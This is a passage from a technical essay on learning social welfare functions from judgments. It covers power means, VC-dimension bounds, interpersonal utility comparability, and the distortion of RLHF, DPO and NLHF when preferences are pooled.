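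The proposition relies heavily on using one σ for everyone. Because the same function turns utility differences into choice probabilities for all types, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the better option whether the chooser is Ana or Ben, so their utility differences are already in a common unit. Suppose that Ana chooses policy A over policy B 95% of the time, while Ben and Chloe each choose B over A 73% of the time. With a shared σ, Ana's difference is 3 and theirs are 1 each, so A wins by 3 to 2. But if Ben and Chloe were tired and answered three times as noisily, with choice probabilities σ((u_i(y_2) − u_i(y_1))/3), the same percentages would imply a difference of 3 for each of them, and B would win by 6 to 3.

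If noise levels can differ between people, the choices determine only the ratio of each person's utility differences to their noise. Multiplying any one person's utilities and noise by the same positive number then leaves their predicted choices unchanged. If we also required the ranking to stay the same under every such rescaling, the only weighted sums left would be those that give all the weight to one person. The argument from the data therefore supports adding people's utilities only if we have some reason to believe that people who choose equally consistently care equally much.

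## Equal weights and the number of examples needed

Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the argument from choice data determines the weights in the sum. The usual way to set them is to assume anonymity, which means that swapping two people's utilities leaves W unchanged. For example, W must be the same whether Ana has 9 and Chloe has 1 or Ana has 1 and Chloe has 9. W then depends only on how many people are at each level of utility, so in a weighted sum all the weights must be equal. Anonymity presupposes a common scale, because a rule that treats Ana and Chloe alike would no longer do so if we multiplied only Chloe's utilities by ten.

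Anonymity is easy to defend for an official who acts for the public and has no reason to favour particular people. But when W combines the utilities of groups of different sizes, equal weights would favour people in small groups. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) therefore uses a weaker condition, under which each group keeps its weight when groups are relabelled. It also requires W to stay the same when a group is split into two parts with the same utility. If the weights are shares of the population, individuals are still treated equally. A charity that gives its dispatchers more say than its donors does not treat them equally, so a learner would have to find the weights from data.

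How much anonymity helps depends on how finely we measure utility. With 20 people and two levels, an anonymous and monotone judge can only set a minimum number of people who must be at the high level, so the VC dimension falls from 184,756 to 1. With three levels it is 11. With ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, 10,015,005 utility vectors remain different after we ignore who is who. Their totals lie between 0 and 180, so at least 55,332 of them must share a total. If we list the utilities in each of these from worst off to best off, no vector is at least as good as another at every position. An anonymous and monotone judge may therefore approve any selection of them, so the VC dimension is at least 55,332. On a continuous scale the VC dimension is infinite even with anonymity, because there are infinitely many pairs with the same total, such as (0, 100), (1, 99) and (49, 51), that remain different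 when we ignore who is who.

The saving is much greater when anonymity is combined with an assumption about the form of W. An additive rule for 20 people and ten levels has a VC dimension of at most 181. If everybody has the same term g, there are only nine numbers to learn, and the bound falls to 10. The bound falls even further, from 231 to 4, for the quadratic rule that Epstein and Segal proposed to accommodate coin tosses, which is not additive. Its 230 coefficients are reduced to three, one each for the sum of the utilities, the sum of their squares and the sum of the products of all pairs.

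### Power means

On a continuous scale we still have to limit the shape of g. The power means do this with a single number p. For positive utilities and weights w_i that add up to 1,

M_p(u) = (w_1 u_1^p + ... + w_n u_n^p)^(1/p),

and at p = 0 the formula becomes the weighted product u_1^(w_1) × ... × u_n^(w_n). For the two policies introduced at the start, with equal weights, this gives:

| | Minimum (p = −∞) | p = −1 | Product (p = 0) | Average (p = 1) | p = 2 |
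|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (9, 5, 1) | 1 | 2.29 | 3.56 | 5 | 5.97 |
| Policy B (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A lower p gives more influence to the worst off. The judge prefers policy B when p is below about 0.29 and policy A when it is above. *Optimal Voting* (2026) also uses the family as a general objective for designing voting rules. The paper includes the maximum (p = ∞) mainly because it is a special case of the family, and notes that it largely represents unfairness.

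Like the Nash rule, every other power mean with a finite p ranks outcomes in the same order as an additive function. If p is positive, raising M_p to the p-th power gives the sum of the terms w_i u_i^p and keeps the order of outcomes. If p is negative, the power reverses the order, so we add a minus sign to the sum. The mean and the sum are therefore interchangeable for a learner who sees only comparisons. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, points out that they differ for a learner who sees scores. A power mean is always in the same units as the utilities, but the sum of squares is in squared units and the sum of logarithms is not in units of utility, so an error of 0.1 in the sum means something different at each p.

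Axioms also justify the family. Continuity, monotonicity and separability make W an increasing function of a sum, as in the theorem of Debreu and Gorman, and the symmetry conditions give everybody the same term g apart from the weight. The next axiom is that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes the ranking. Suppose g is smooth and the judge considers taking a little utility from Ana to give a little to Ben. Whether this is an improvement depends on the ratio of the slopes of g at their two levels. Since rescaling must not matter, this ratio can depend only on the ratio of the levels. If we set the slope at 1 to be 1, then g'(ab) = g'(a) g'(b) for all positive a and b, and the only continuous solutions are powers. If we write the slope as u^(p−1), then g is u^p up to a constant factor, or log u when p = 0.

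Two more axioms fix the units by requiring that doubling everyone's utility doubles W and that W is 1 when everyone's utility is 1. Cousins also requires that some small transfer from the best-off to the worst-off member does not lower W, which limits p to at most 1.

Pardeshi and colleagues describe the power means as the only functions that satisfy a set of axioms "such as monotonicity, symmetry, and scale invariance", and credit the result to Kevin Roberts (1980) and Cousins. The three axioms they name are not enough to single out the power means, because the egalitarian judge who subtracts half the gap between best off and worst off satisfies all three, yet no power mean ranks outcomes as she does. Separability excludes her, so anyone who restricts the search to power means with finite p has already assumed additivity. The family includes the minimum only as a limit.

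The axioms also require utilities with a shared unit and a meaningful zero. A table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which rules remain when utilities are less comparable. The sum is the only rule left if we can compare only differences in utility between people, and the minimum and maximum are the only rules left if we can compare only levels.

### Learning p and the weights

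With equal weights, p is the only unknown, and each comparison narrows it down. A judge who prefers policy B to policy A has a p below 0.29. For other pairs, the preference may switch several times as p increases, but Pardeshi and colleagues show that it switches at most d − 1 times for d equally weighted people.

This limits the VC dimension. For 18 people, each comparison switches at most 17 times as p runs from minus infinity to infinity, so seven comparisons divide the line into at most 7 × 17 + 1 = 120 stretches, with one pattern of answers in each. Shattering seven comparisons would take 2^7 = 128 patterns, so the VC dimension is at most 6. If the weights are known but unequal, up to 2d − 1 switches are possible, and the general bound is

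VC dimension < 2(log₂ d + 1),

which gives at most 10 for 18 people and at most 41 for a million. Each further doubling of the population adds only 2 to this bound.

If the weights are unknown, there are d − 1 more numbers to learn, and the bound becomes 8(d log₂ d + 1), which is 608 for 18 people. The proof for this case first fixes p, so that the judge's answers depend on which side of each of a set of planes the weights lie. It then counts how many times the possible patterns of answers can change as p varies.

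The lower bounds on the VC dimension in the same lemma appear in the wrong order. As printed, they are d − 1 for known weights and log₂ d + 1 for unknown weights. For 18 people with known weights, the lower bound would be 17, which contradicts the upper bound of 10. The proof in the appendix obtains log₂ d + 1 for known weights, by varying p alone, and d − 1 for unknown weights, by setting p to 1 and varying the weights. With the order corrected, the VC dimension for 18 people is between 5 and 10 if the weights are known and between 17 and 608 if they are not.

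These results show how the number of examples needed grows, but they are little use for estimating the number itself. For 18 people with known weights, the published guarantee requires about four million comparisons to come within 10 percentage points of the best power mean's error rate. That is a worst-case figure with loose constants, so it is a poor forecast of the number needed in practice.

Judges also make mistakes. If each answer is wrong with the same known probability ρ, the bound on the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10% and 25 for one of 40%. Pardeshi and colleagues also analyse a judge who errs more often in close cases. The probability of choosing u over v is then

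M(u)^τ / (M(u)^τ + M(v)^τ),

where τ measures how consistent the judge is. At τ = 1, the judge picks a policy with twice the welfare of the alternative two times out of three. The learner estimates τ together with p and the weights.

If the judge gives exact scores and the weights are known, one score is enough to find p, because M_p increases with p unless everyone has the same utility. For example, a judge who gives policy A a score of 3.56 must be using p = 0. With noisy scores, the bound on the number of examples doesn't depend on the number of people, but it grows with the square of u_max(u_max − u_min), where u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest possible utilities. This is because the error is measured as the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. If we express utilities in units a tenth as large, every utility becomes ten times larger and every squared error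 a hundred times larger. To stay below the same fixed tolerance, the learner must reduce the squared error by a factor of 100. The guaranteed error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the bound rises by a factor of 10,000. The judge is no harder to learn, and a tolerance that changed with the units would cancel the effect. Comparisons don't have this problem because rescaling everyone's utilities doesn't change which policy has the higher power mean.

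### The food-donation experiments

The main experiments used the utility functions of the 18 food-donation stakeholders from WeBuildAI, a project in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with the nonprofit to design its allocation policy. Each function used eight features to rate a possible recipient organisation, including travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since the organisation last received food. Applying all 18 functions to one organisation gives one utility vector.

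The utilities thus came from real people, but the welfare judgments were simulated. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a p and a random set of weights, computed the welfare of each organisation, added noise, and tested whether their algorithm could recover p and the weights. The algorithm tries 71 values of p between −3.5 and 3.5, adjusts the weights by gradient descent for each, and keeps the combination that fits best. It starts the descent from 19 different points because convergence was slow for certain weights.

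In the experiment with scores, the judge had p = 2.72. With more examples and less noise, both the fitted weights and the fitted p moved towards the true ones, and the fitted rule predicted new scores about as well as the true rule did. In the experiment with comparisons, the judge had p = −1.62, and each organisation was compared with ten others drawn at random. The weights and predictions again improved with more data, but the fitted p varied more. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that this is because changing a negative p has little effect on how well the rule fits the comparisons. In support, they report that when they repeated the experiment with p = 1.62, the fitted p agreed much better with the true one as τ decreased, even though a lower τ means noisier answers. An imprecise p is a problem for a learner who wants to know how much priority the judge gives to the worst off, but not for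 one who only wants to imitate the judge.

They also ran simulations with invented utilities between 1 and 1,000. On average, only about 71% of the training comparisons were labeled correctly, but with known weights the fitted rules were still correct on more than 93% of noise-free comparisons, regardless of the number of people. With unknown weights, accuracy fell as the number of people grew, at about the rate expected from the d log d bound.

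These simulations are good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether the assumptions hold. Every simulated judge used a power mean, so no experiment shows what happens when the true W lies outside that family. The judge with p = 2.72 is also strange, because anyone with p above 1 prefers (3, 1) to (2, 2), and Cousins's transfer axiom would exclude such a judge. The utilities had to be known, positive and already on one scale. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that real estimates of utility are inaccurate and leave that case to future work. They add that running the algorithm for a whole nation, with some 10^8 people, could take too much computation to be practical.

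### When the utilities are estimates

Requiring utilities to be positive obscures a difficulty in estimating them. In the 2021 paper, Cousins considers an analyst who knows W and needs only to measure each group's utility. Suppose everyone in the first group has a utility of 1, while in the second group a fraction q have 1 and the rest have 0. The groups' average utilities are then 1 and q. If W is a weighted product that gives the second group a weight of 0.05, welfare is q^0.05.

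If nobody in the second group has a utility of 1, welfare is 0. If one person in a million has, it is about 0.50. An analyst who samples a thousand members of the group will almost certainly find only zeros either way, so cannot tell a welfare of 0 from one of 0.50. A smaller weight on the group makes the two cases even harder to distinguish. With a weight of 0.01, welfare is still 0.50 when q, the share of the group with a utility of 1, is 10^−30. For any sample size, there is a weight so small that the sample is not enough to distinguish the cases, so the number of samples needed has no upper limit. This happens because a group at exactly zero makes the whole product zero, however small its weight. In a weighted sum, the first two cases would differ by only 0.05 millionths.

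In the 2023 paper, Cousins proves that the number of samples needed remains polynomial if p stays a fixed distance from 0 and no group's weight is much smaller than an equal share. The bound grows exponentially as p approaches 0 or a weight becomes tiny. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the bound by 64 for a product whose smallest weight is one third, compared with 4 for a sum. In a simulation with 100 samples from each of two groups, with average utilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the welfare estimates varied widely for p near 0 and much less for p further away.

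Measuring harm instead of utility avoids this. Cousins defines "malfare" as a power mean of the groups' losses, with p at least 1 so that larger losses count for more. The error in malfare is never larger than the largest error in any group's loss. With five groups, losses between 0 and 1, and 1,000 samples per group, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability for every such p. Subtracting utilities from a large constant turns them into nonnegative losses, but for any fixed p, malfare gets closer to a plain average as the constant grows, so the priority for the worst off disappears.

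These results concern the measurement of utilities, whereas those of Pardeshi and colleagues concern the judge's p and weights. The two are connected through u_min, the lowest utility. For a judge who errs more in close cases, the bound on the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of log(u_max/u_min). The bound is nine times as large if the highest utility is a thousand times the lowest instead of ten times, and it grows without limit as the lowest utility approaches zero.

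A learner who infers utilities from people's choices may also have to ask each person more than once. When each annotator makes a single comparison, the learner sees how often the population prefers one response to another but not whether the same people lose out every time. Halpern and colleagues report that the learner cannot tell from such data which of two responses is better under a more egalitarian objective, even if utilities are linear in known features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of types of people, and any W can then be optimised. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* similarly finds that the average of people's utility parameters is enough to maximise total welfare, but that an objective that penalises inequality also requires their variances and covariances. Maximising the sum therefore requires less information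 about people's utilities, an advantage that is easy to overlook when the utility vectors are given.

### Learning without additivity

All the power means with finite p are additive, so their success doesn't show whether a learner needs additivity. Rank-dependent rules provide the test. They list the utilities from the worst off to the best off and give each position a weight:

W = a_1 u_(1) + a_2 u_(2) + ... + a_n u_(n),

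where u_(1) is the lowest utility and u_(n) the highest. Gini-type rules, named after the statistician Corrado Gini, give the largest weight to the lowest position and decreasing weights to the others. The judge who subtracts half the gap between best off and worst off is one of these. For three people her weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

These rules are anonymous, but they are not separable unless all the weights are equal, because a change in Chloe's utility can alter Ana's position and hence her weight. They are as easy to learn as a weighted sum because W is linear in the utilities once each vector is sorted. The VC dimension for comparisons among 18 people is therefore at most 18. Melnikov and Hüllermeier (2019) fitted rules of this kind without individual scores, learning those scores and the position weights jointly from the overall scores.

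Giving up additivity can make a class of rules much harder to learn. Pardeshi and colleagues cite work by Basu and Echenique (2020) on individual choice under uncertainty, where a person may judge a gamble by its expected utility under the worst of several probability distributions. That class of rules has an infinite VC dimension because a minimum over an unrestricted set of weightings can take so many shapes, whereas the minimum of n utilities is a single rule.

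Neural networks show how much a sum can express when we allow several of them. Zaheer and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, built networks that transform each member's input, add up the results, and pass the totals through a second network. In principle this form can express any continuous anonymous function, including the minimum. For two people, we can see why from the total s of their utilities and the total q of their squares. The lower utility is

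(s − √(2q − s²)) / 2.

If the utilities are 4 and 8, then their sum is s = 12, the sum of their squares is q = 80, and the formula gives (12 − 4)/2 = 4. For n people, the sums of the first n powers determine all the utilities up to their order. The sum in such a network therefore doesn't show that the function is additive in the sense used here, which allows one term per person followed only by an increasing transformation. The design guarantees only anonymity, so any further reduction in the number of examples needed must come from limiting the network's size or from how it is trained.

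Research on teams of cooperating agents studies the reverse problem, in which the learner observes a reward for the whole team and has to find a value for each agent's actions. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), introduced by Sunehag and colleagues in 2017, assume that the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. Each agent can then choose its own best action, and together these choices maximize the team's value. QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues (2018), preserves this property while assuming only that the team's value increases with each agent's value.

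Both assumptions can fail. Suppose two robots earn 8 if they lift a table together, lose 12 if only one of them lifts, and get 0 if neither does. The first robot does better by lifting only if the second lifts too. No single value for "lift" can reflect this, so neither a sum nor any other increasing function fits the rewards. Later methods such as QTRAN and QPLEX relaxed the restrictions to cover such cases. But Hu and colleagues (2021) found that a carefully tuned QMIX matched or beat several of its more flexible successors on a standard set of StarCraft battles, and that allowing only increasing functions sometimes made learning more efficient.

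The robots' case violates the assumption that an agent's value depends only on its own action, which corresponds to self-regarding utility. It is not a counterexample to additivity across individuals, because if each robot's utility could depend on what both robots do, giving each robot half of the team's reward would make the sum exact. The history is still instructive for learning W, because a restriction that was false in some cases did less harm in practice than its critics had expected.

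For comparisons among 18 people whose utilities lie on a continuous scale, the families compare as follows:

| Family of rules | Additive? | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone and anonymous | Not in general | Infinite |
| Sum of arbitrary increasing terms | Yes | Infinite |
| Weighted sum | Yes | At most 18 |
| Power mean, equal weights | Yes, for finite p | At most 6 |
| Power mean, unknown weights | Yes, for finite p | 17 to 608 |
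| Rank-dependent | Not in general | At most 18 |
| Anonymous quadratic | Not in general | At most 3 |

Additivity is thus neither necessary for learning W from a moderate number of examples nor, on a continuous scale, sufficient. In each learnable family, a small set of numbers determines the whole rule. This is true of additive rules whose terms have a simple shape, and also of several rules that violate separability. A shortage of data therefore does not favour a power mean over a Gini-type rule, and the case for additivity must rest on the arguments about risk, unaffected people and what choices can reveal. A learner who is unsure can fit both rules to the same judge's answers. The most informative questions change only the utility of an unaffected person, such as Chloe's move from 4 to 12, because no additive rule can reproduce a preference that changes as a result.

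## A common scale for different people's utilities

The rules compared so far take utility vectors as inputs, and nearly all of them need Ana's utilities to be comparable with Chloe's, though they differ in how much comparability they need. Suppose we replace each person's utility u_i with φ_i(u_i), where φ_i is an increasing function. If the new numbers describe the same facts, W should rank the outcomes as before. An assumption about comparability specifies which of these replacements are permitted. The more replacements it permits, the less information the numbers carry, and the fewer rules keep the same ranking under all of them.

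Amartya Sen developed this method in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) worked out many of its consequences. The table below assumes that W ranks one outcome above another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two, and that W treats everyone alike unless the lack of information makes this impossible. The numbers b and b_i are positive.

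| What we can compare between people | Permitted replacements for u_i | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a_i + b_i u_i, or any increasing φ_i | One person dictates |
| Gains and losses | a_i + b u_i | Sum |
| Levels | φ(u_i), with the same φ for everyone | Minimum with ties broken by the next worst off, or another fixed position |
| Percentage changes | b_i u_i, for positive utilities | Product |
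| Levels, gains and losses | a + b u_i | Sum, minimum, Gini-type rules |
| Levels, gains, losses and ratios | b u_i, for positive utilities | All of these except dictatorship, and the other power means |

Suppose there are two people, Ana and Ben, and the judge's ranking of utility pairs (Ana's first) doesn't depend on the zero and unit we choose for each person. Suppose also that she prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), so she sides with Ana. In any other conflict, Ana prefers some (a, b) to (a', b') and Ben prefers the reverse. We can choose a new zero and unit for Ana that turn 1 into a and 0 into a', and a new zero and unit for Ben that turn 0 into b and 1 into b'. The judge must therefore side with Ana here too, even if Ana gains a thousandth and Ben loses a million. She can't be indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1) either. If she were, doubling Ana's utilities would make (2, 0) tie with (0, 1),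 and therefore with (1, 0), although (2, 0) is better for Ana and no worse for Ben.

Kenneth Arrow had already proved in 1951 that a rule based only on people's rankings must be dictatorial under similar conditions. Sen showed that using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not avoid this result as long as each person's utilities are on a separate scale.

If the units are comparable but the zeros are not, we can subtract a different constant from each person's utilities without changing how the judge ranks the options. Subtracting 4 from Ana's utilities and 1 from Ben's turns (9, 1) and (4, 6) into (5, 0) and (0, 5), which tie because the judge treats the two people alike. Any two vectors with the same total tie for the same reason, so only the total matters. The argument for the product is the same after taking logarithms, since multiplying Chloe's utilities by ten adds a constant to their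 logarithms. The product therefore doesn't require common units, but it requires a meaningful zero for each person.

Comparing only levels rules out trade-offs. Suppose the judge prefers (5, 4) to (10, 1). Some increasing function leaves 1 and 5 unchanged but sends 4 to 1.001 and 10 to a million. She must then prefer (5, 1.001) to (1,000,000, 1), so the smallest gain to the worse off outweighs any loss to the better off. A judge who starts with the opposite preference must always side with the better off. With more people, rules based only on the median are also allowed, and d'Aspremont and Gevers used separability to exclude them. For a judge who sides with the worse off, that leaves the leximin rule, which compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst off if those tie, and so on. Leximin is separable but not continuous, so the theorem of Debreu and Gorman doesn't apply to it.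 On a continuous scale no single number can represent its ranking, so it is not strictly a social utility function.

The table also shows which errors are harmless under each rule. A learner that gets the zero of Chloe's utility scale wrong can still maximise the sum correctly, and one that gets her unit wrong can still maximise the product. Under Gini-type rules, either error can lead to the wrong choice. These rules are easy to fit when the utilities are known, but that is less of an advantage when the learner has to estimate the utilities first.

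### Can anyone make the comparison?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. He told of an official who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that a Brahmin was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this answer but saw no way to refute it by the methods that settle other factual disputes. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption, however reasonable, and not a finding of economics.

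Harsanyi replied in 1955 that we make such comparisons the way we make other inferences about minds. If two people have the same background and physiology and behave identically, he argued, it is unscientific to suppose a hidden difference in how strongly they feel. When people do differ, we use what we know about the effects of the difference. For example, we assume that a meal means more to someone who has not eaten for two days because we know how hunger generally affects people.

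This answers the Brahmin fairly well, since he has no evidence for the factor of ten. It is less helpful when we don't know how the differences between people affect what they feel. Suppose Ben complains loudly about every delay and Ana never complains. Ben may suffer more, or he may only be more expressive. Harsanyi's principle rules out invented differences, but Ben and Ana do differ, and we don't know how to convert that difference into units of utility.

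Extended preferences offer another way to make the conversion. An ordinary preference compares outcomes, while an extended preference compares being one person in one outcome with being someone else in a different outcome, where being a person means having their tastes as well as their circumstances. Two such judgments can place a person on someone else's scale. Suppose Chloe's utilities run from 0 to 1, and a judge thinks that being Chloe at her worst is as good as being Ana at utility 2, and being Chloe at her best is as good as being Ana at utility 5. A utility of u on Chloe's scale is then 2 + 3u on Ana's. Thirty-four such judgments would put all 18 stakeholders in the food-donation experiments on one scale.

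However, judges may disagree. Harsanyi thought they would agree if they knew enough, because anything that causes their preferences to differ can be included in what they compare. If Ana prefers a quiet life because of her upbringing, we ask judges about a quiet life with that upbringing. Broome objected that a cause of a preference need not be one of its objects. Ana's upbringing can shape how she ranks all lives, including lives with other upbringings, so adding it to the description of each life doesn't guarantee that Ben will rank them as she does. The objection seems right, and it means that extended preferences give each judge a common scale for different people's utilities, but that scale may differ between judges.

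A learner that only has to imitate one judge can avoid most of this dispute. If somebody records Chloe's utilities in units a tenth as large, her numbers become ten times bigger and her fitted weight falls to a tenth, so the predictions stay the same. But fitted weights of 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Ana do not show that the judge favours Ben, because she may care about them equally and believe that he has more at stake. The learner cannot separate the weight from the unit. If it assumes equal weights, it needs the right units beforehand.

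### Strong preferences and steady choices

As the argument from choice data showed, choices in the Bradley–Terry model fix only the ratio of a person's utility differences to their noise level, s. Someone who cares twice as much looks the same as someone who chooses half as noisily. If there is no judge and s can differ between people, everyone's unit is free as well as their zero, and only the dictatorial rules in the first row of the table remain.

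Most applications set s to 1 for everyone. This statistical simplification also treats the people who choose most consistently as the ones who care most. An expert who immediately spots a mistake in a medical answer would be assigned a large utility difference, while a patient whom the mistake could harm, but who notices it only half the time, would be assigned almost none. If consistency reflects attention, knowledge or practice at least as much as concern, the learned sum gives extra weight to attentive and knowledgeable people. Setting s to 1 for everyone moves us from the first row of the table to the second, where the sum is available.

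### What pooled choices hide

Even with a shared noise level, choices pooled without recording who made them can favour the wrong option, as they did with the short, medium and long summaries. The reason is easier to see with only two options, a and b, and two populations with s = 1 for everyone:

| Population | Utility difference in favour of a | Share choosing a | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
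| Two equal camps | +2 for 50%, −2 for 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Intense minority | +4 for 32.4%, −1 for 67.6% | 50% | 0.62 |

In the equal camps, supporters of a choose it 88% of the time and opponents 12%, for an average of 50% across the population. In the second population, the minority chooses a 98.2% of the time and the majority 26.9%, which also averages to 50% across the population. Option a has the greater total welfare in the second population, but the pooled data are the same as for the equal camps, even with infinitely many choices. Reversing all the signs gives a third population in which a still wins 50% of the time but b is better by 0.62.

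The win rate doesn't reflect these differences because the logistic curve flattens. Raising a difference from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the chance of choosing a, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10, so strong preferences affect the win rate too little. Halpern and colleagues state more generally that such pairs of populations exist unless the choice probability is linear in the utility difference. If it were linear, the average difference could be calculated from the win rate. An older model by Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011) has this property. Each person's utilities add up to 1, and each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so an option's expected number of votes is its total utility.

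The example also depends on utility differences being distributed asymmetrically. If they are symmetric around their mean, as in a bell curve, an option wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when its mean utility is higher. Pooled choices can favor the option with lower mean utility when a minority feels strongly and the majority mildly, or when the people on one side differ more among themselves than those on the other. A learner could therefore assume symmetry instead of collecting more data, but it could not check that assumption using the pooled choices alone.

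A 50% win rate might also come from a population in which everyone is indifferent and picks at random because the question requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can distinguish this hidden indifference from lasting differences between people. The distinction between the equal camps and the indifferent population doesn't matter for the sum, because the mean difference is 0 in both, but it matters to a judge who cares how utility is distributed.

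### How much welfare can be lost

A learner that cannot be sure of finding the best option may still find a fairly good one, and distortion measures how far short of the best its choice can fall. For each population that could have produced the data, we divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the option the learner's rule selects. The rule's distortion is the largest of these ratios. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 5 means that it may achieve only a fifth of that.

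Without a limit on utilities, the distortion is infinite. Suppose one person in a thousand has utility M for option a and 0 for b, while everyone else has 0 for a and 1 for b. That person can change the share choosing a by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however large M is. If a rule picks b as a result, the average utility is 0.999, while a would have given M/1,000, which has no upper limit. Utilities also need a common zero, because adding the same positive constant to everyone's utilities brings the ratio of the two averages closer to 1.

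Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, avoid the problem by assuming that every utility lies between 0 and 1. They note that this is weaker than the usual assumptions in the field, because nobody has to use the whole range. Someone whose utilities run only from 0.4 to 0.5 has little at stake. They also assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a parameter β that is the same for everyone. They call β the temperature, but it corresponds to 1/s, so a high β means little noise. At β = 5, someone whose utilities for two options differ by 1, the maximum, picks the better option 99.3% of the time.

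They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. The bound is 1.08 for β = 1, 1.31 for β = 2 and 5.00 for β = 10, and for large β it is about half of β. The proof uses an intense minority again. Let β = 10, and let 4.8% of people have utility 1 for option a and 0 for everything else, while the others have utility 0 for a and 0.01 for everything else. These numbers balance so that every option wins half of its comparisons against every other. The average utility of a is 0.048 and that of any other option is 0.0095, a ratio of 5. Since the data look the same for every option, a rule can only guess which one is a, and with many options it will almost always guess wrong.

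The bound is moderate if even the strongest preferences leave some doubt about what a person will choose. It becomes large when some people care so much that their choices are nearly certain, because their choices would look almost the same if they cared even more. But any finite guarantee here also depends on noise in people's choices. In the older theory, people always choose the option they like better, so a choice doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues report that the distortion of any deterministic rule then grows at least with the square of the number of options, and that it still grows with the square root of that number even with randomised rules and normalised utilities. With Bradley–Terry choices and a fixed β, the best achievable distortion no longer grows with the number of options.

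The methods that Gölz and colleagues compare all train language models on people's pairwise choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one utility function to everybody's pooled choices and trains the model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate utility function but is equivalent in their analysis. With no other constraint, both select the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In practice a trained model must also stay close to an earlier version of itself, so they analyse each method with and without this requirement:

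| Method | Distortion, free choice of response | Distortion, model must stay close to its earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

NLHF reaches the lower bound exactly, for a reason that takes only a few lines. Although the logistic curve is not straight, it lies below a straight line over the permitted range. If x beats y with probability p, then

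p − 1/2 ≤ β(U(x)/4 − kU(y)),

where U is average utility and k = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, with σ the logistic function. The best option cannot beat the NLHF mixture more than half the time. Putting the mixture in place of x and the best option in place of y makes the left side at least 0, so the best option's average utility is at most 1/(4k) times that of the mixture. This ratio is the lower bound given above.

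The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the model can give. Let β = 10, and suppose two people in 10,000 have utility 1 for response b and 0 for a and c. Everyone else has utility 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. Response c wins nearly every comparison, but the few people who prefer b make it beat c about 2.5 times in 10,000, while a beats c only 2.2 times. If c appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted scores depend almost entirely on how often a and b beat c, so b scores higher than a. If the earlier version of the model almost never produces c, training can in practice select only a or b. It selects b, whose average utility is 1/500 of a's.

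Such an extreme imbalance is unlikely to arise by accident, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can perform this badly when the compared responses come from the earlier version. They also point out that the website Chatbot Arena uses the same method, ranking language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. For large β, some lower-ranked model could therefore have about β times the average utility of the top-ranked one.

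### Asking each person for more

The most direct remedy is to record two answers from each person. Suppose we ask everyone in the two populations above to compare a and b twice, and their errors are independent. In the population with equal camps, 39.5% choose a both times, compared with 36.1% in the population with the intense minority and 25% in a population of indifferent people. The errors must be independent because, if people repeat their first answer, the figure is 50% in all three populations. Asking about different pairs reduces this problem.

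Shirali and colleagues use such paired answers to correct DPO. They estimate how much people's utility differences vary around the mean and adjust the predicted win rates accordingly, but their formula treats the logistic curve as nearly straight. Even with the correct mean supplied, it gives a variance of 2.3 for the equal camps, where the true value is 4, and 2.2 for the intense minority, where the true value is 5.5. In a simulation with three types of people, the correction moved the trained model away from compromise responses and towards those with the highest average utility. A correction stronger than the theoretical one worked even better, as we would expect if the estimated variance is too low.

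They also show how to find the exact sum when someone of every type answers every question. Suppose again that Ana prefers policy A by 3, while Ben and Chloe each prefer policy B by 1. All three choose A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.069, and all three choose B with probability 0.047 × 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.025. When they agree, they therefore choose A 73% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a utility difference of 1, the sum 3 − 1 − 1. This works because each person's odds of choosing A are the exponential of their utility difference, so multiplying the odds adds the differences.

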